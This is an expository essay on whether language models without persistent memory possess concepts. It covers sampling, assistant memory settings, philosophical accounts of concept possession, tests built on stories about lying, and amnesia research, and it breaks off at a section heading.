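# Testing whether language models possess concepts when they keep no memory between sessions

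## What a model keeps and loses between sessions

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants that run on such models, and people ask them whether an argument holds, whether a contract is fair or whether somebody lied. The answers often read like those of a person who has the concept in question, but people dispute whether the model has it too. Philosophers disagree about what having a concept requires, and language models add another difficulty. A model on its own keeps nothing of a conversation once it ends, and the next conversation starts from the same trained program.

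Testers can ask the same model about one concept in hundreds of separate conversations and check whether it applies the concept the same way each time. Because the model keeps no memory between conversations, any agreement cannot come from looking back at its earlier answers.

### An example: the concept of a lie

Lying is a good test case because most people can tell it apart from two similar concepts once they hear the details. Suppose Dora ate Sam's cake, and Sam asks her whether she did.

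In one version, Dora knows whose cake it was. She answers "No, I didn't" so that Sam will believe her, and she has lied. In another, there were two similar boxes in the fridge and Dora mistook Sam's for her own. She gives the same answer, but it is an honest mistake. In a third, Dora knows what she did and replies, "Ben was in the kitchen all morning." Sam concludes that Ben ate the cake, as Dora intended. She has misled Sam with a true statement, which is not usually considered a lie.

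The lie and the mistake use the same false sentence and differ only in what Dora believes, so a model that calls every false statement a lie will get the mistake wrong. The misleading remark about Ben has the same aim as the lie but is true, and a model that calls every deception a lie will get it wrong. As a working definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to have the hearer believe it. Philosophers disagree about borderline cases. Some, for instance, count a brazen denial as a lie even when the speaker expects nobody to believe it. A tester can leave such cases out, or at least not mark a model wrong on them.

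### Weights, context and sampling

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Later rounds adjust the weights towards the kinds of answer the developer wants. Ordinary conversations after training don't change the weights, so they are the same in every session with one version of a model. But a company can put a new model behind an old product name, so sessions under the same name may use different weights.

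The *context* is the text a model can read while it produces its next word. It includes the user's question, any instructions from the developer or tester, and what the model has written so far in that conversation.

*Sampling* is how the words come out. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could produce next, converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one. The chosen token joins the context and the process repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

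p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Take an invented case in which only "Yes" and "No" are serious candidates and "No" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, "No" comes up 73% of the time, so two runs with identical wording give different answers about 39% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the figures are 88% and 21%. Two opposite answers can therefore come from exactly the same weights and exactly the same question, and a single answer is weak evidence of anything.

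Wording is a separate source of variation. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, a paper on software agents that run on language models, argue that seemingly trivial differences in phrasing can dramatically change a model's response. They also describe the results of lowering the temperature as mixed. The studies they cite on phrasing date from 2021 to 2024, so a tester has to measure how far the claim holds for 2026 models.

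### One question in two fresh sessions

A *session* is one conversation with a model, from an empty context to its end. A *fresh session* contains no text from any earlier session except what the tester adds.

Suppose a tester opens a new session, types in the story of the two boxes and asks, "Did Dora lie?" The weights turn that text into probabilities, and "No" gets, say, 88%. The model samples "No" and explains that Dora made an honest mistake. The tester then closes the session.

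In a second fresh session, the tester tells the same story in other words and ends with "Was that a lie?" The weights are identical, but the new wording changes the input to the calculation, and the probability of "No" may now be only 60%. This time the model samples "Yes". Because "Yes" is now part of the context, the model will probably generate a justification for it, and the tester reads a fluent explanation of why Dora lied.

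The second session contains no record that the model gave the opposite answer in the first, so only the tester, who has both transcripts, can see the conflict. The tester can't tell from one pair of answers whether the new wording or chance caused the difference. Running each wording a hundred times would help. If "Yes" turns up around 12 times with the first wording and around 40 times with the second, the wording affects the answer.

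If the tester had asked both questions in one session, the first answer would have been in the context when the model produced the second. Matching answers might then show only that the model had stayed consistent with its first answer.

### Three things called memory

People use the word "memory" for several features of these systems, and the difference matters for every test that follows.

A model starts every session with the knowledge stored in its weights. It can complete "The capital of France is" without being given a document, because training has adjusted the weights so that "Paris" is the likely next word. The weights also store whatever the model has learned about how people use the word "lie".

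A model can also use the text in its current context. If a user mentions Dora at the start of a conversation, the model can refer to her an hour later, provided that the earlier text is still in the context. Programmers can connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide to the API for its Claude models, this interface is stateless by default, so the programmer must send the full conversation again with every request. The earlier replies need not be genuine, since a tester can write one in which the model calls Dora a liar. Perrier and Bennett conclude that any appearance of persistence here depends on how the user selects, summarises and appends the earlier text. The record also omits anything the model never wrote down, and researchers have run experiments on this gap.

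*Persistent memory* is any store that carries information from one session into a later one, as a notebook would for a person who forgot each day overnight. The models discussed here have knowledge in their weights and text in their context, but no persistent memory.

A company can store a conversation without giving the model persistent memory in this sense. In late 2026, Anthropic was also testing "message threads", which store the conversation on its servers so that the programmer sends only the new messages within a session. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. A tester who starts a new thread for each question still gets a fresh session each time.

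Perrier and Bennett argue that an agent in the ordinary sense should be recognisable as the same agent from one occasion to the next, and that a stateless system is hard to recognise in this way because it recalls none of its commitments and may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow. This is a fair worry about goals and promises, but extending it to concepts requires further argument. A consistent way of distinguishing lies from mistakes could be stored in the weights, which all sessions share, even if no session leaves a record.

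### Assistants that carry text over

Many people use language models through products with persistent memory, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all added to their assistants by late 2026. These products save text outside the model and place some of it in the context of later sessions. A tester who overlooks this may believe that two sessions are independent when one contains notes on the other.

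According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It searches the user's history only when the history seems likely to help. This is worse for a tester than a search every time would be, because old text may enter one session in a series and not the next. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

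Users can turn memory off in the settings or open a "temporary chat". OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, promised that temporary chats "won't use memory", but on 29 August 2026 Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT*, reported that they now could, citing the company's release notes from the two preceding days. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users who want a temporary chat without memory must now choose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, and they cannot change the choice afterwards. Even then, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. This is unlikely to affect questions about cake but might affect questions that probe the concept of a threat.

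Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, so what a user mentions in one chat can be available in the next. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* contrasts this with "a stateless chat interface", which is what a tester wants. Turning memory off for a single chat before the first message stops Claude from using stored memories, searching old chats or saving anything new. Other conversations can still find that chat through a search, so the tester has to turn memory off in every session of the series. An incognito chat also runs without stored memories, but according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude can still read the user's profile, including personal preferences. The profile doesn't come from earlier sessions, but it is the same in all of them and could make a model's answers look more uniform than they would otherwise be.

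Google's Gemini can also remember facts and preferences across conversations and use past chats to personalise its answers, depending on the user's eligibility and settings (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). When Google brought the memory setting to Britain, it was on by default, and users there could also import their chat histories from rival assistants (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). In early 2026, paying subscribers in the United States could turn personalisation off for one chat. This cut off the persistent memory, but Google noted that Gemini could still use earlier parts of the same chat as context and that personalisation would be on again in the next new chat.

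Turning off memory does not keep chats out of training. If a separate setting is on, OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models. The weights don't change within a version, but the text of a test could help shape the weights of a later one, which would then start the same test in a different state from its predecessor.

It is cleaner to test the bare model through an API than to use the products, because the tester then decides what goes into the context. However, the results may not apply to the assistant that the public uses, which also has saved notes and its developer's instructions.

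### What a behavioural test looks at

In a *behavioural test*, the tester sends the model a text and scores its response without examining the weights or the calculations in between. Outsiders often have no alternative when a company keeps a model's weights private. Perrier and Bennett also say that nobody can reliably identify agency in a model's internal activity, so observers depend mainly on what the system produces. It is harder to determine whether outputs are enough to establish that a model has a concept.

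Many recent models produce working text, called "thinking", before they answer, and the tester may not see this part of the output. In one of Anthropic's examples, a programmer asks a Claude model to pick the Latin name of the ant from three options and gets back the single letter C. The programmer pays for 32 tokens of output because the working text counts, but the reply leaves that text blank unless the programmer has asked for a summary. A model that writes out a definition of lying before it judges Dora may do better than one that answers at once, but a tester who sees only "No" can't tell which the model did.

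## What it is to possess a concept

Philosophers have proposed several conditions for possessing a concept, mostly with human thinkers in mind. Some concern what a thinker can do, which a tester can check fairly directly. Others concern what a thinker's inner states are about, or what a system's designers built it to do, and a model's answers are only indirect evidence of these.

### Sorting and inferring

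Many philosophers treat having a concept as an ability. In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor attacks this view, which he regards as the characteristic doctrine of twentieth-century philosophy of mind in the English-speaking world. He first sets out a bare version of it, in which having a concept means being able to sort and to infer. Sorting means telling the things a concept correctly applies to, called its *extension*, from the things it doesn't. As an example of inferring, someone who has the concept of a tree and hears that an old woman swallowed one will accept that she swallowed a plant.

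On the usual version of the view, every concept comes with some inferences, but only some also come with a sorting condition. The concept of red has one because people can pick out red things, but "and" has no instances to pick out. Lies can be sorted, but a sorting test on them is partly an inference test, because whether Dora lied to Sam about the cake depends on what she believed. Sam can't see her belief, and a model that reads the story has to infer it before it can sort the story correctly.

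Christopher Peacocke developed the inferring half in a book of 1992. His example, which Fodor quotes, is the concept of conjunction, the one that English speakers express with "and". It involves three steps:

- from "p and q", infer p;
- from "p and q", infer q;
- from p together with q, infer "p and q".

To have the concept, a thinker must find these steps "primitively compelling", which roughly means accepting them without needing an argument, and must do so because the steps have these forms. Suppose Ben tells Sam that Dora was hungry and the fridge was open. If Sam accepts that Dora was hungry only because she always is, his conclusion is right, but the way he reached it doesn't meet the condition.

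Peacocke also requires that a possession condition not be circular, so it must not rely on the thinker already using the concept in her beliefs or judgements. For example, "A person has the concept of a lie if she judges lies to be lies" fails because she needs the concept of a lie to judge that something is one.

One could write a condition for possessing the concept of lying on the same pattern. A thinker must be ready to infer from "Dora lied to Sam when she said p" that Dora believed p was false and wanted Sam to believe p. The thinker must also be ready to infer that Dora lied if told that she said p to Sam, believed it was false and wanted Sam to believe it. A model that meets this condition should make both inferences. In some fresh sessions, the tester can describe what Dora said, believed and intended, and ask whether she lied. In others, the tester can tell the model that Dora lied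 and ask what follows.

Peacocke's phrase about form also implies that the steps should work whatever the lie is about. Made-up words help test this. Dora tells Sam, "The glorp is in the vave." She believes that it isn't, and she wants Sam to think that it is. A reader can see that she has lied without knowing what a glorp is. If a model judges the cake story correctly but the glorp story incorrectly, it may be relying on something about cake stories.

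### Thinking about something as such

Fodor's own, much shorter account is that having the concept of a dog means being able to think about dogs as such. The words "as such" matter because, if dogs are Granny's favourite animals, somebody can think about them under that description without having the concept of a dog. On this account, sorting dogs and drawing conclusions about them are things a thinker may do with a concept she already has, and Fodor gives three arguments against counting these abilities as part of having the concept.

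Fodor begins by asking which inferences a thinker has to accept to possess a concept. If she has to accept all of them, two people who disagree about anything to do with lies have different concepts of a lie. Because beliefs differ between people and keep changing, nobody would share a concept with anyone else, or even keep the same concept from one moment to the next. If she has to accept only some, there must be a principled way to choose them. "Liars disbelieve what they say" looks like part of the concept, while "liars avoid eye contact" looks like an ordinary belief about liars. Philosophers call inferences of the first kind *analytic*, and Fodor argues that nobody has explained what makes an inference analytic.

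Testers face the same problem when they write a marking scheme, since including a question implies that a wrong answer counts against having the concept. The all-inferences view also implies, strangely, that even slight retraining could replace every concept a language model had. Sessions with one version of the model could still share a concept, since they share the same weights.

Fodor's second argument is that recognitional abilities don't combine the way concepts do. People who can think about brown things and about cows can also think about brown cows, and this ability to build thoughts out of parts explains how they can have so many different thoughts. Nobody can recognise every dog, since some are too far away and others died long ago. So on an ability account, having a concept can require only recognising good examples in good conditions. But conditions that are good for recognising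 each of two features may be bad for recognising them together. In Fodor's example of a night-flying bluebird, daylight is best for seeing that something is blue, and night is best for finding out what flies at night. Someone could have both abilities and still be unable to recognise the bird. If concepts were made of such abilities, that person could have both concepts and be unable to combine them.

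The concept of lying also combines awkwardly with others. A silent lie, such as Dora's nod when Sam asks whether Ben ate the cake, is an atypical example of both lying and silence, because most lies are spoken and people usually communicate nothing by staying silent.

The third argument is the most troublesome for a tester. Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone with the concept of a barker but no concept of a dog would sort dogs perfectly. Testing her on a dog that couldn't bark would show which concept she was using, but for some pairs of concepts no such case is possible. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles and vice versa, so no amount of sorting will show which feature a person is using. Any finite set of answers also fits more than one rule. Fodor concludes that sorting shows possession of a concept only if the person sorts by that concept,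 which she can't do unless she already has it.

Fodor finds the same circularity in Peacocke's condition for "and". People might accept the three steps from reflex or because of a rare disease. To rule such people out, Peacocke must require that they accept the steps for the right reason, which they can't have unless they already understand "and". Fodor argues that appealing to form doesn't help, because the logical form of "John swims and Mary swims" includes the "and", while its grammatical form alone doesn't make any inference valid.

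Peacocke has answered much of this. He says his theory needs inferences that a thinker can know to be good without checking the world, but not inferences that are true purely because of what words mean. He explains how concepts combine by what they refer to. "Brown" picks out brown things and "cow" picks out cows, so "brown cow" picks out whatever is both. A person who understands the parts can then understand the whole, even if she is bad at recognising brown cows in fog. He also allows that possession may consist in an implicit conception, which is information that guides a thinker's use of a concept even if she can't state it. Neither a reflex nor a disease seems to involve one. But someone still has to describe the conception without using the concept, so the account may still be circular.

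For brown cows, Peacocke's answer seems right about thought, but a tester should still take the bluebird example seriously. A model that does well on lies and on silence may do badly on silent lies, so the tester has to check the combination separately.

Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, traces part of the dispute to a difference of purpose. Fodor wants a theory of concepts that helps explain how minds work, while Peacocke wants one mainly for the theory of knowledge, which asks when people are justified in what they believe. Rives takes a middle position, on which certain judgements are part of having a concept but knowledge and rationality are not. This would make testing easier, because testers can record a model's judgements much more easily than they can establish whether it was justified in making them.

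McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, points out that being able to think about something is also an ability, so Fodor has not escaped the view he attacks. McGinn argues that someone can have a concept without being able to think with it, just as a paralysed person has legs but can't walk. A person with a splitting headache, for example, may keep her concepts while being unable to think with them. He also argues that the ability isn't enough for possession, because somebody who could press a button to have a concept installed would be able, in a sense, to think about its object before she had the concept. McGinn prefers to say that a concept is a mental representation that can combine with others and that normally makes thinking about its object possible.

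If McGinn is right about headaches, a failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks the concept than it seems, because a confusing prompt could stop a model from using a concept it has.

Fodor's account doesn't make any particular behaviour part of possessing a concept, so on his account no test could settle whether a model has one. Still, a model that can think about lies as such should usually be able to distinguish thinking of an event as a lie from thinking of it under another description. Suppose that Dora's lie was the only thing she said at noon, and that Sam knows what she said at noon but trusts her. If asked whether Sam thinks he has heard a lie, a model that swaps "what Dora said at noon" for "Dora's lie" will wrongly say yes. The tester can also use stories in which the usual signs of lying are missing, or in which an honest person shows all of them.

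### Recombining concepts

Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Philosophers call this the *generality constraint*. For example, if a model can think that Dora lied and that Ben slept, it must also be able to think that Ben lied and that Dora slept. Evans pictured each thought as the point where two series cross. For the thought that Dora lied, one series contains thoughts about Dora doing different things, and the other contains thoughts about different people lying. A thinker needs only n + m concepts to think n × m thoughts about n people and m actions, so concepts of four people and five actions, nine in total, give twenty thoughts.

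Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, show that how much the generality constraint demands depends on what counts as being able to have a thought, what counts as having it, and how many of the combinations are necessary. The constraint is trivial if all three standards are low, but even people may fail it if all three are high. Evans conceded that it may be an ideal to which human thought only roughly conforms. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for his strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker version.

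The standard for having a thought matters most when testing a language model. Any fluent model can turn "Dora lied to Sam" into "Sam lied to Dora" just by swapping the names. If having the thought includes grasping what would make it true, the tester has to ask what follows from each sentence, such as who believed the statement was false and whom the liar wanted to convince. A model with the concept of lying should reverse those answers too, even with names and settings that rarely occur together.

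Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way to meet the generality constraint. An animal might be able to represent a blue fruit only when it sees one, whereas a person can imagine one whenever she likes. A tester who types "Ben lied" has already combined Ben with lying for the model. The model has a harder task if the tester asks what would have to change in the original story for Ben to be the liar, because it then has to work out for itself what Ben would have said and believed.

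Philosophers disagree over whether the generality constraint covers combinations that are grammatical but absurd, such as the standard example, "Caesar is prime." Evans exempted cases in which the predicate doesn't suit the subject. Camp opposes such restrictions in a 2004 article listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'generality constraint'*. An equivalent sentence about lying would be "The number seven lied to Sam." A model that replied that this is false because numbers have no beliefs would be using one of the main inferences about lying. This supports Camp, since it is hard to see how anyone could reject the sentence for that reason without understanding it. But Evans could accept a model's answer that the sentence is meaningless. A tester can ask about such sentences but should keep the results out of the main score.

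The constraint excludes some mental states. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that those representing rough quantities don't recombine freely, so their content isn't conceptual. Recombination can therefore fail even in a mind that has many concepts, and a tester shouldn't assume that a model that recombines words that refer to people will do the same with everything else.

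### Intuitions that track the truth

Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, distinguishes two ways of having a concept. A man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh has the concept in a weak sense, because he has beliefs about arthritis. But he misunderstands it, since arthritis is a disease of the joints. To possess a concept fully, or "determinately", a person must have no such misunderstandings and no gaps in understanding, such as not knowing whether a contract has to be in writing.

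Bealer explains full possession of a concept through intuitions. A person has an intuition, in his sense, when something seems true to her as she considers it. She can believe something without this happening. Bealer believes many mathematical theorems because he has followed the proofs, although they don't seem true or false to him. Something can also seem true without being believed, as when one line in an optical illusion still looks longer after a person has measured both and knows they are equal.

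His everyday example is the polygon. Suppose somebody uses the word well but has never considered whether a triangle is a polygon. Her concept might cover every closed figure with straight sides, or only those with five or more. If she understands the concept fully and thinks clearly about the question, a triangle will seem to her to be a polygon exactly when it is one. The same should hold for every question about what it is to be a polygon.

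People get tired and make mistakes, so Bealer doesn't require that her first answer be right. He imagines her collecting intuitions about examples, building a theory from them, testing it on new examples and starting again. She also becomes more intelligent and attentive and acquires more concepts. An answer is *stable* if, after some point, no further improvement would change it. For a proposition p about the concept, the basic form of the analysis is

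p is true ⇔ ◇(the thinker settles stably that p)

where ◇ means "it is possible that" and the thinker understands p in the same way throughout. Read from right to left, the formula says that her stable answers are correct. Read from left to right, it says that her intuitions are complete enough to reach every truth of the relevant kind.

The second half is too strong for some concepts, such as water, because reflection can't reveal that water is H₂O. For these Bealer asks that reflection settle more general matters, such as that water is a kind of stuff, and that the thinker could keep learning truths about it without changing how she understands it. A person who can't tell a beech from an elm doesn't yet understand either fully, because learning enough about them would change his understanding. Lying seems closer to the polygon, since nobody needs experiments to find out what lying is.

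Another version of the cake story can serve the same purpose as the triangle example. Dora thinks she ate Sam's cake, but the cake she ate was her own. She tells Sam, "I didn't eat your cake," which is true although she believes it is false. She lied by the working definition used so far, but only tried to lie if the definition also requires the statement to be false. A tester can ask whether the speaker lied, using different stories across many new sessions, then give the model more time to work or more cases to compare and see whether its answers become consistent.

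The method has two weaknesses. A tester must decide which answer is right before scoring anything, whereas Bealer deliberately leaves such questions to the thinker's idealised reflection. Bealer also warns that a person may pick up beliefs by rote from texts she trusts while her intuitions still contain gaps or mistakes. This is a serious worry for a language model, whose training text may include many definitions of lying. New cases help, because the model can't repeat an answer from that text. But the tester can still observe only the pattern of answers that intuitions in Bealer's sense would produce, which doesn't show that anything seems true to the model.

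### Concepts as an interface

Shea treats concepts in his book as a connection between different kinds of information, and he replies to commentators on the book in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. One commentator, Fisher, explains the idea in *Distinctively Human* with the example of lavender. A person can reason in words that lavender is a purple plant and therefore that some plants are purple. She can also imagine seeing lavender by her front door and hearing the bees, and then decide to plant it there. She uses the same concept in both cases. Shea compares a concept to a device that a user can plug into different systems, in this case systems for seeing, smelling, moving and feeling.

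Fisher argues that language models fail this "plug-and-playability" test. They can't see or smell lavender, so they can't simulate doing so. She also says that they seem to have no equivalent of long-term memory for facts about it, because they generate each reply afresh from statistical patterns. This second point is less convincing because a model's weights partly serve as stored knowledge, even if they keep no separate record of each fact. Fisher grants that the inner workings of these models remain largely hidden.

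Shea regards "concept" as a theoretical term with more than one possible definition. A demanding definition could require everything he finds in human thinking, including working memory, control of attention and links to the senses. A narrower one could require only that a system can combine its representations freely for any purpose. Young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals might then have concepts without having all the powers of human thought. Shea still sees a deep difference between people and current chatbots, which don't mix kinds of information as people do, but he doesn't think this difference alone shows that chatbots lack concepts.

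He is also unsure how complete the difference is. A model that has learned from text which colours resemble each other might already have something like a special system for colour. Developers can also add pictures and video, or connect a model to a robot.

A suitable test for the concept of lying would make the verdict depend on a scene. Suppose Sam's name is on one side of a cake box, and that side faces the back of the fridge. Dora takes a slice without moving the box and later says, "I didn't know it was yours." If the tester turns the box so that the name faces the front, Dora could have seen it, and the verdict on whether she lied may change. Someone who combines spatial information with the concept should follow both changes. A text-only model could also do this by reasoning in words, so a pass would fit Shea's narrower definition without showing that the model had imagined the fridge.

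### What the system is for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin focuses on what a system is supposed to do rather than what it can do. His main example of a bare text predictor is GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict the next word. He compares it with an imagined medical chatbot that also takes in and produces text, but does so to ask people about their symptoms and recommend treatment.

Butlin argues that a system has the concept of skin only if it can represent skin, and that what a system represents depends on what it needs to keep track of to do its job. A text predictor needs to keep track of words, so it could represent that people often write "rash" after "skin" without representing anybody's skin. The medical chatbot succeeds only if its diagnosis is right, so it needs information about the patient's actual rash. To have the concept, the chatbot must also be able to recombine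 its representations, as Evans required, and Butlin thinks a good one would be able to.

The obvious objection is that GPT-3 could answer questions about the world, getting 64.3% right on a set of trivia questions without any worked examples. Butlin replies that true sentences are often common, so a system that had learned only which sentences are common would get many answers right, and would probably also repeat popular mistakes. He also argues that people's later use of GPT-3 for other tasks doesn't change what it represents, because only the purpose that shaped a system fixes that, just as using a dictionary to prop a door open doesn't change what the dictionary is for.

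Butlin doesn't think the medical chatbot needs to have had a headache to possess the concept of one. People share many concepts through language, often by deferring to those who know more. The man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh can still talk to his doctor about arthritis, because he means whatever the doctor means and will accept correction. A chatbot that called a pen mark a tattoo, and stopped when a user corrected it, would be deferring in the same way. Possessing a concept in this way requires less than Bealer's full possession, which the man's mistake about his thigh rules out.

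Today's assistants fit neither of Butlin's examples neatly, because their training continues after text prediction. If the later training rewards correct answers about the world, his argument gives some reason to treat an assistant more like the medical chatbot. The strength of that reason depends on what the training rewarded, which the developer may not disclose.

Two systems could give identical answers and differ in what their makers built them to do, so conversation alone can't establish that a model possesses a concept on this account. A tester would also need to find out how the developers trained it. Behaviour can still provide some evidence. A tester can ask questions for which a popular wrong answer appears in print more often than the right one. A tester can also correct the model's use of a word and then ask about a new case in the same session. The correction will be gone in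 the next session, so the original mistake will return if the weights reliably produce it.

### Matching tests to accounts

| Account | Behaviour to expect from a model with the concept | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and inferring (Peacocke) | It infers disbelief and intent from "lied", and "lied" from a statement with both, whatever the topic. | Ask for verdicts in some fresh sessions and consequences in others, and include made-up words. |
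| Thinking about lies as such (Fodor) | The account requires none, but the model should usually keep lies apart from things that merely accompany them. | Describe one event in two ways, or remove the usual signs of lying. |
| Generality constraint (Evans) | It can change who lied to whom and follow the consequences. | Swap the roles and ask who believed what, with absurd combinations scored separately. |
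| Reliable intuitions (Bealer) | Its answers to new cases are correct and settle as conditions improve. | Use cases that separate two definitions, then repeat them with more time and more examples. |
| Interface between kinds of information (Shea) | On the demanding definition, it uses spatial or sensory information in its verdicts. | Make the verdict depend on what somebody could see, then rearrange the scene. |
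| Function (Butlin) | It follows the facts where common wording is misleading, and it accepts correction. | Examine how developers trained it, then test popular mistakes and corrections within a session. |

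## Whether possessing a concept requires memory

Most of these accounts expect a thinker who has a concept to use it in much the same way on different occasions. A model without persistent memory can't look back at any earlier session, and this suggests an argument that it has no concepts:

1. To possess a concept, a thinker must apply it the same way over time.
2. To apply it the same way over time, the thinker must remember earlier applications.
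3. A model without persistent memory remembers no applications from earlier sessions.
4. So it doesn't possess any concepts.

Someone who accepts the argument that possessing a concept requires memory could say, at most, that a model possesses concepts for the length of one conversation, while its earlier answers are still in the context.

The demand that a thinker use a concept the same way over time is too strong if taken literally. Suppose Ben learns at breakfast what a lie is and dies before lunch without using the word twice. He still had the concept that morning, because having it depends on how he would have answered if asked again. People also waver over hard cases, so the demand should cover only clear ones and allow an occasional slip. This weaker demand is plausible, although Fodor would reject it. If a model would call Dora's honest mistake a lie in half of all new sessions, it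 is hard to say which concept it is using. But the weaker demand concerns what a thinker would say, and memory is not part of it.

The argument's weak point is the claim that using a concept steadily requires remembering earlier uses. If every use required the memory of an earlier one, nobody could use a concept for the first time. A defender could reply that the thinker must at least remember the examples from which she learned the concept. Studies of people with amnesia are directly relevant to this reply.

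### Word meanings without remembered events

Psychologists distinguish *episodic* memory, for events in a person's own life, from *semantic* memory, for facts and word meanings. Adults with amnesia may be unable to say what happened an hour ago but still use the vocabulary they learned before their illness. Such a person could explain what a lie is without recalling any time she used the word, and few healthy people remember learning it.

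Children who develop amnesia early are a harder case, because they have to learn much of what they know without normal episodic memory. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had had damage since childhood to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories of events. Each had a hippocampus 43% to 61% of the average healthy volume, according to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a 2020 review. The review adds that a loss of about 40% probably means that nearly all the neurons there have died. The three had severe difficulty remembering events, yet they had reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge, according to *Slowly learned but not forgotten* (2025).

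Children with developmental amnesia forget birthday parties and can't give a reliable account of their day, according to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* (2023). In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) call it a conundrum that these patients can form knowledge that generalises across events they have forgotten.

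Age at injury may matter. The 2020 review also covers H.M., whose brain surgery as an adult left him unable to form new memories of events. He failed to learn eight new words. His case suggests that an adult may need the hippocampus to learn a new word at a normal pace, but it doesn't suggest that he needed it to keep using words he already knew.

### New categories without remembered examples

Children with developmental amnesia learn over many years and may remember parts of many events, so laboratory studies with new categories offer more control. Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, describe the design of the best-known one, by Knowlton and Squire (1993). Participants looked at 40 dot patterns, all heavily distorted versions of one prototype pattern. The experimenters told them only afterwards that the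 patterns belonged to a single category, then asked which patterns in a new set also belonged to it. The new set contained the prototype four times, 20 slight distortions, 20 heavy distortions and 40 random patterns. In a separate recognition task, participants saw five random patterns eight times each and later had to tell them from five new ones.

People with amnesia were significantly worse than healthy people at recognising old patterns, but not at categorising new ones, where they got 59.9% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. In 1995 Squire and Knowlton reported on E.P., a man whose amnesia was so profound that he recognised old patterns no better than chance. He still got 61.1% of the category judgements right, about as many as healthy people did. *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (1992) tested people on strings of letters that followed hidden rules. Thirteen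 patients did as well as 14 healthy people at judging whether new strings fitted the rules, but worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain has separate systems for recognising particular items and for knowing categories. If they are right, people can apply a category correctly without remembering the examples they learned it from, so the argument from memory fails for people.

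Palmeri and Flanery found a serious flaw in the dot experiment, which is that people can learn the category from the test itself. They told students that a computer had flashed dot patterns at them too quickly to notice, when it had shown none. The students recognised "old" patterns at chance level but got 60.4% of the category judgements right, almost exactly the patients' score. They could learn the category during the test because 44 of the 84 patterns looked rather alike, while the other 40 had no particular resemblance to anything. Flanery, who knew how the test worked but hadn't seen the patterns, scored 81.3% over ten sessions. Palmeri and Mack (2015), in *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, suggest that working memory for the last few patterns, which amnesia spares, is enough.

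E.P.'s score is therefore weak evidence that he kept any knowledge of the category from the study phase. A language model could benefit in the same way if a tester put 84 cake stories into one session, because it could read the earlier stories while answering the later ones.

### One memory system or two

Other psychologists explain both of Knowlton and Squire's results with a single store of remembered examples. On their theory, a person compares a new item with every stored example and adds up the similarities. If S_A is the total for the examples of category A and S_B the total for those of category B, the probability of putting the item in A is

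P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

Recognition depends on the sum S_A + S_B, so an item feels familiar when it closely resembles many stored examples. Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, assumed that amnesia blurs the stored examples without erasing them. Blurring makes it hard to tell an old pattern from a new one, but a new category member still resembles the stored members more than a random pattern does. When Nosofsky and Zaki tested healthy people after a delay, which should also blur memories, the results closely matched the patients'.

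A single store also implies that patients should struggle when a category task requires more detail. Zaki, Nosofsky and colleagues (2003), in *Categorization and recognition performance of a memory-impaired group*, found this deficit when they gave memory-impaired people a more demanding task. According to *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* (2023), people with amnesia can generally tell members of one category from everything else but have trouble telling two new categories apart. Kolodny (1994), in *Memory Processes in Classification Learning*, found that patients sorted dot patterns normally but were severely impaired at learning which of three Italian Renaissance artists had painted a picture. The question remains open because Smith and Minda (2001), in *Journey to the Center of the Category*, argue that people often compare a new item with the centre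 of a category rather than with individual examples.

The evidence as a whole suggests that remembering examples helps people learn some categories, especially difficult ones. The argument from memory still fails. It claims that using a word consistently requires remembering examples and that a language model remembers nothing, but no single meaning of "remember" makes both claims true. If remembering an example means recalling it, the first claim is false, because people with amnesia can use a word consistently without doing so. If it means only that past examples still affect how a person judges new ones, these patients do remember, even on the single-store theory. But the second claim is then false, because a language model's weights are the lasting effect of its training text.

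Cases of amnesia show that a lack of recall isn't enough to rule out a language model having concepts. They don't show that it has them, because people with amnesia have bodies, working memory and a lifetime of other experience.

### The diary of S

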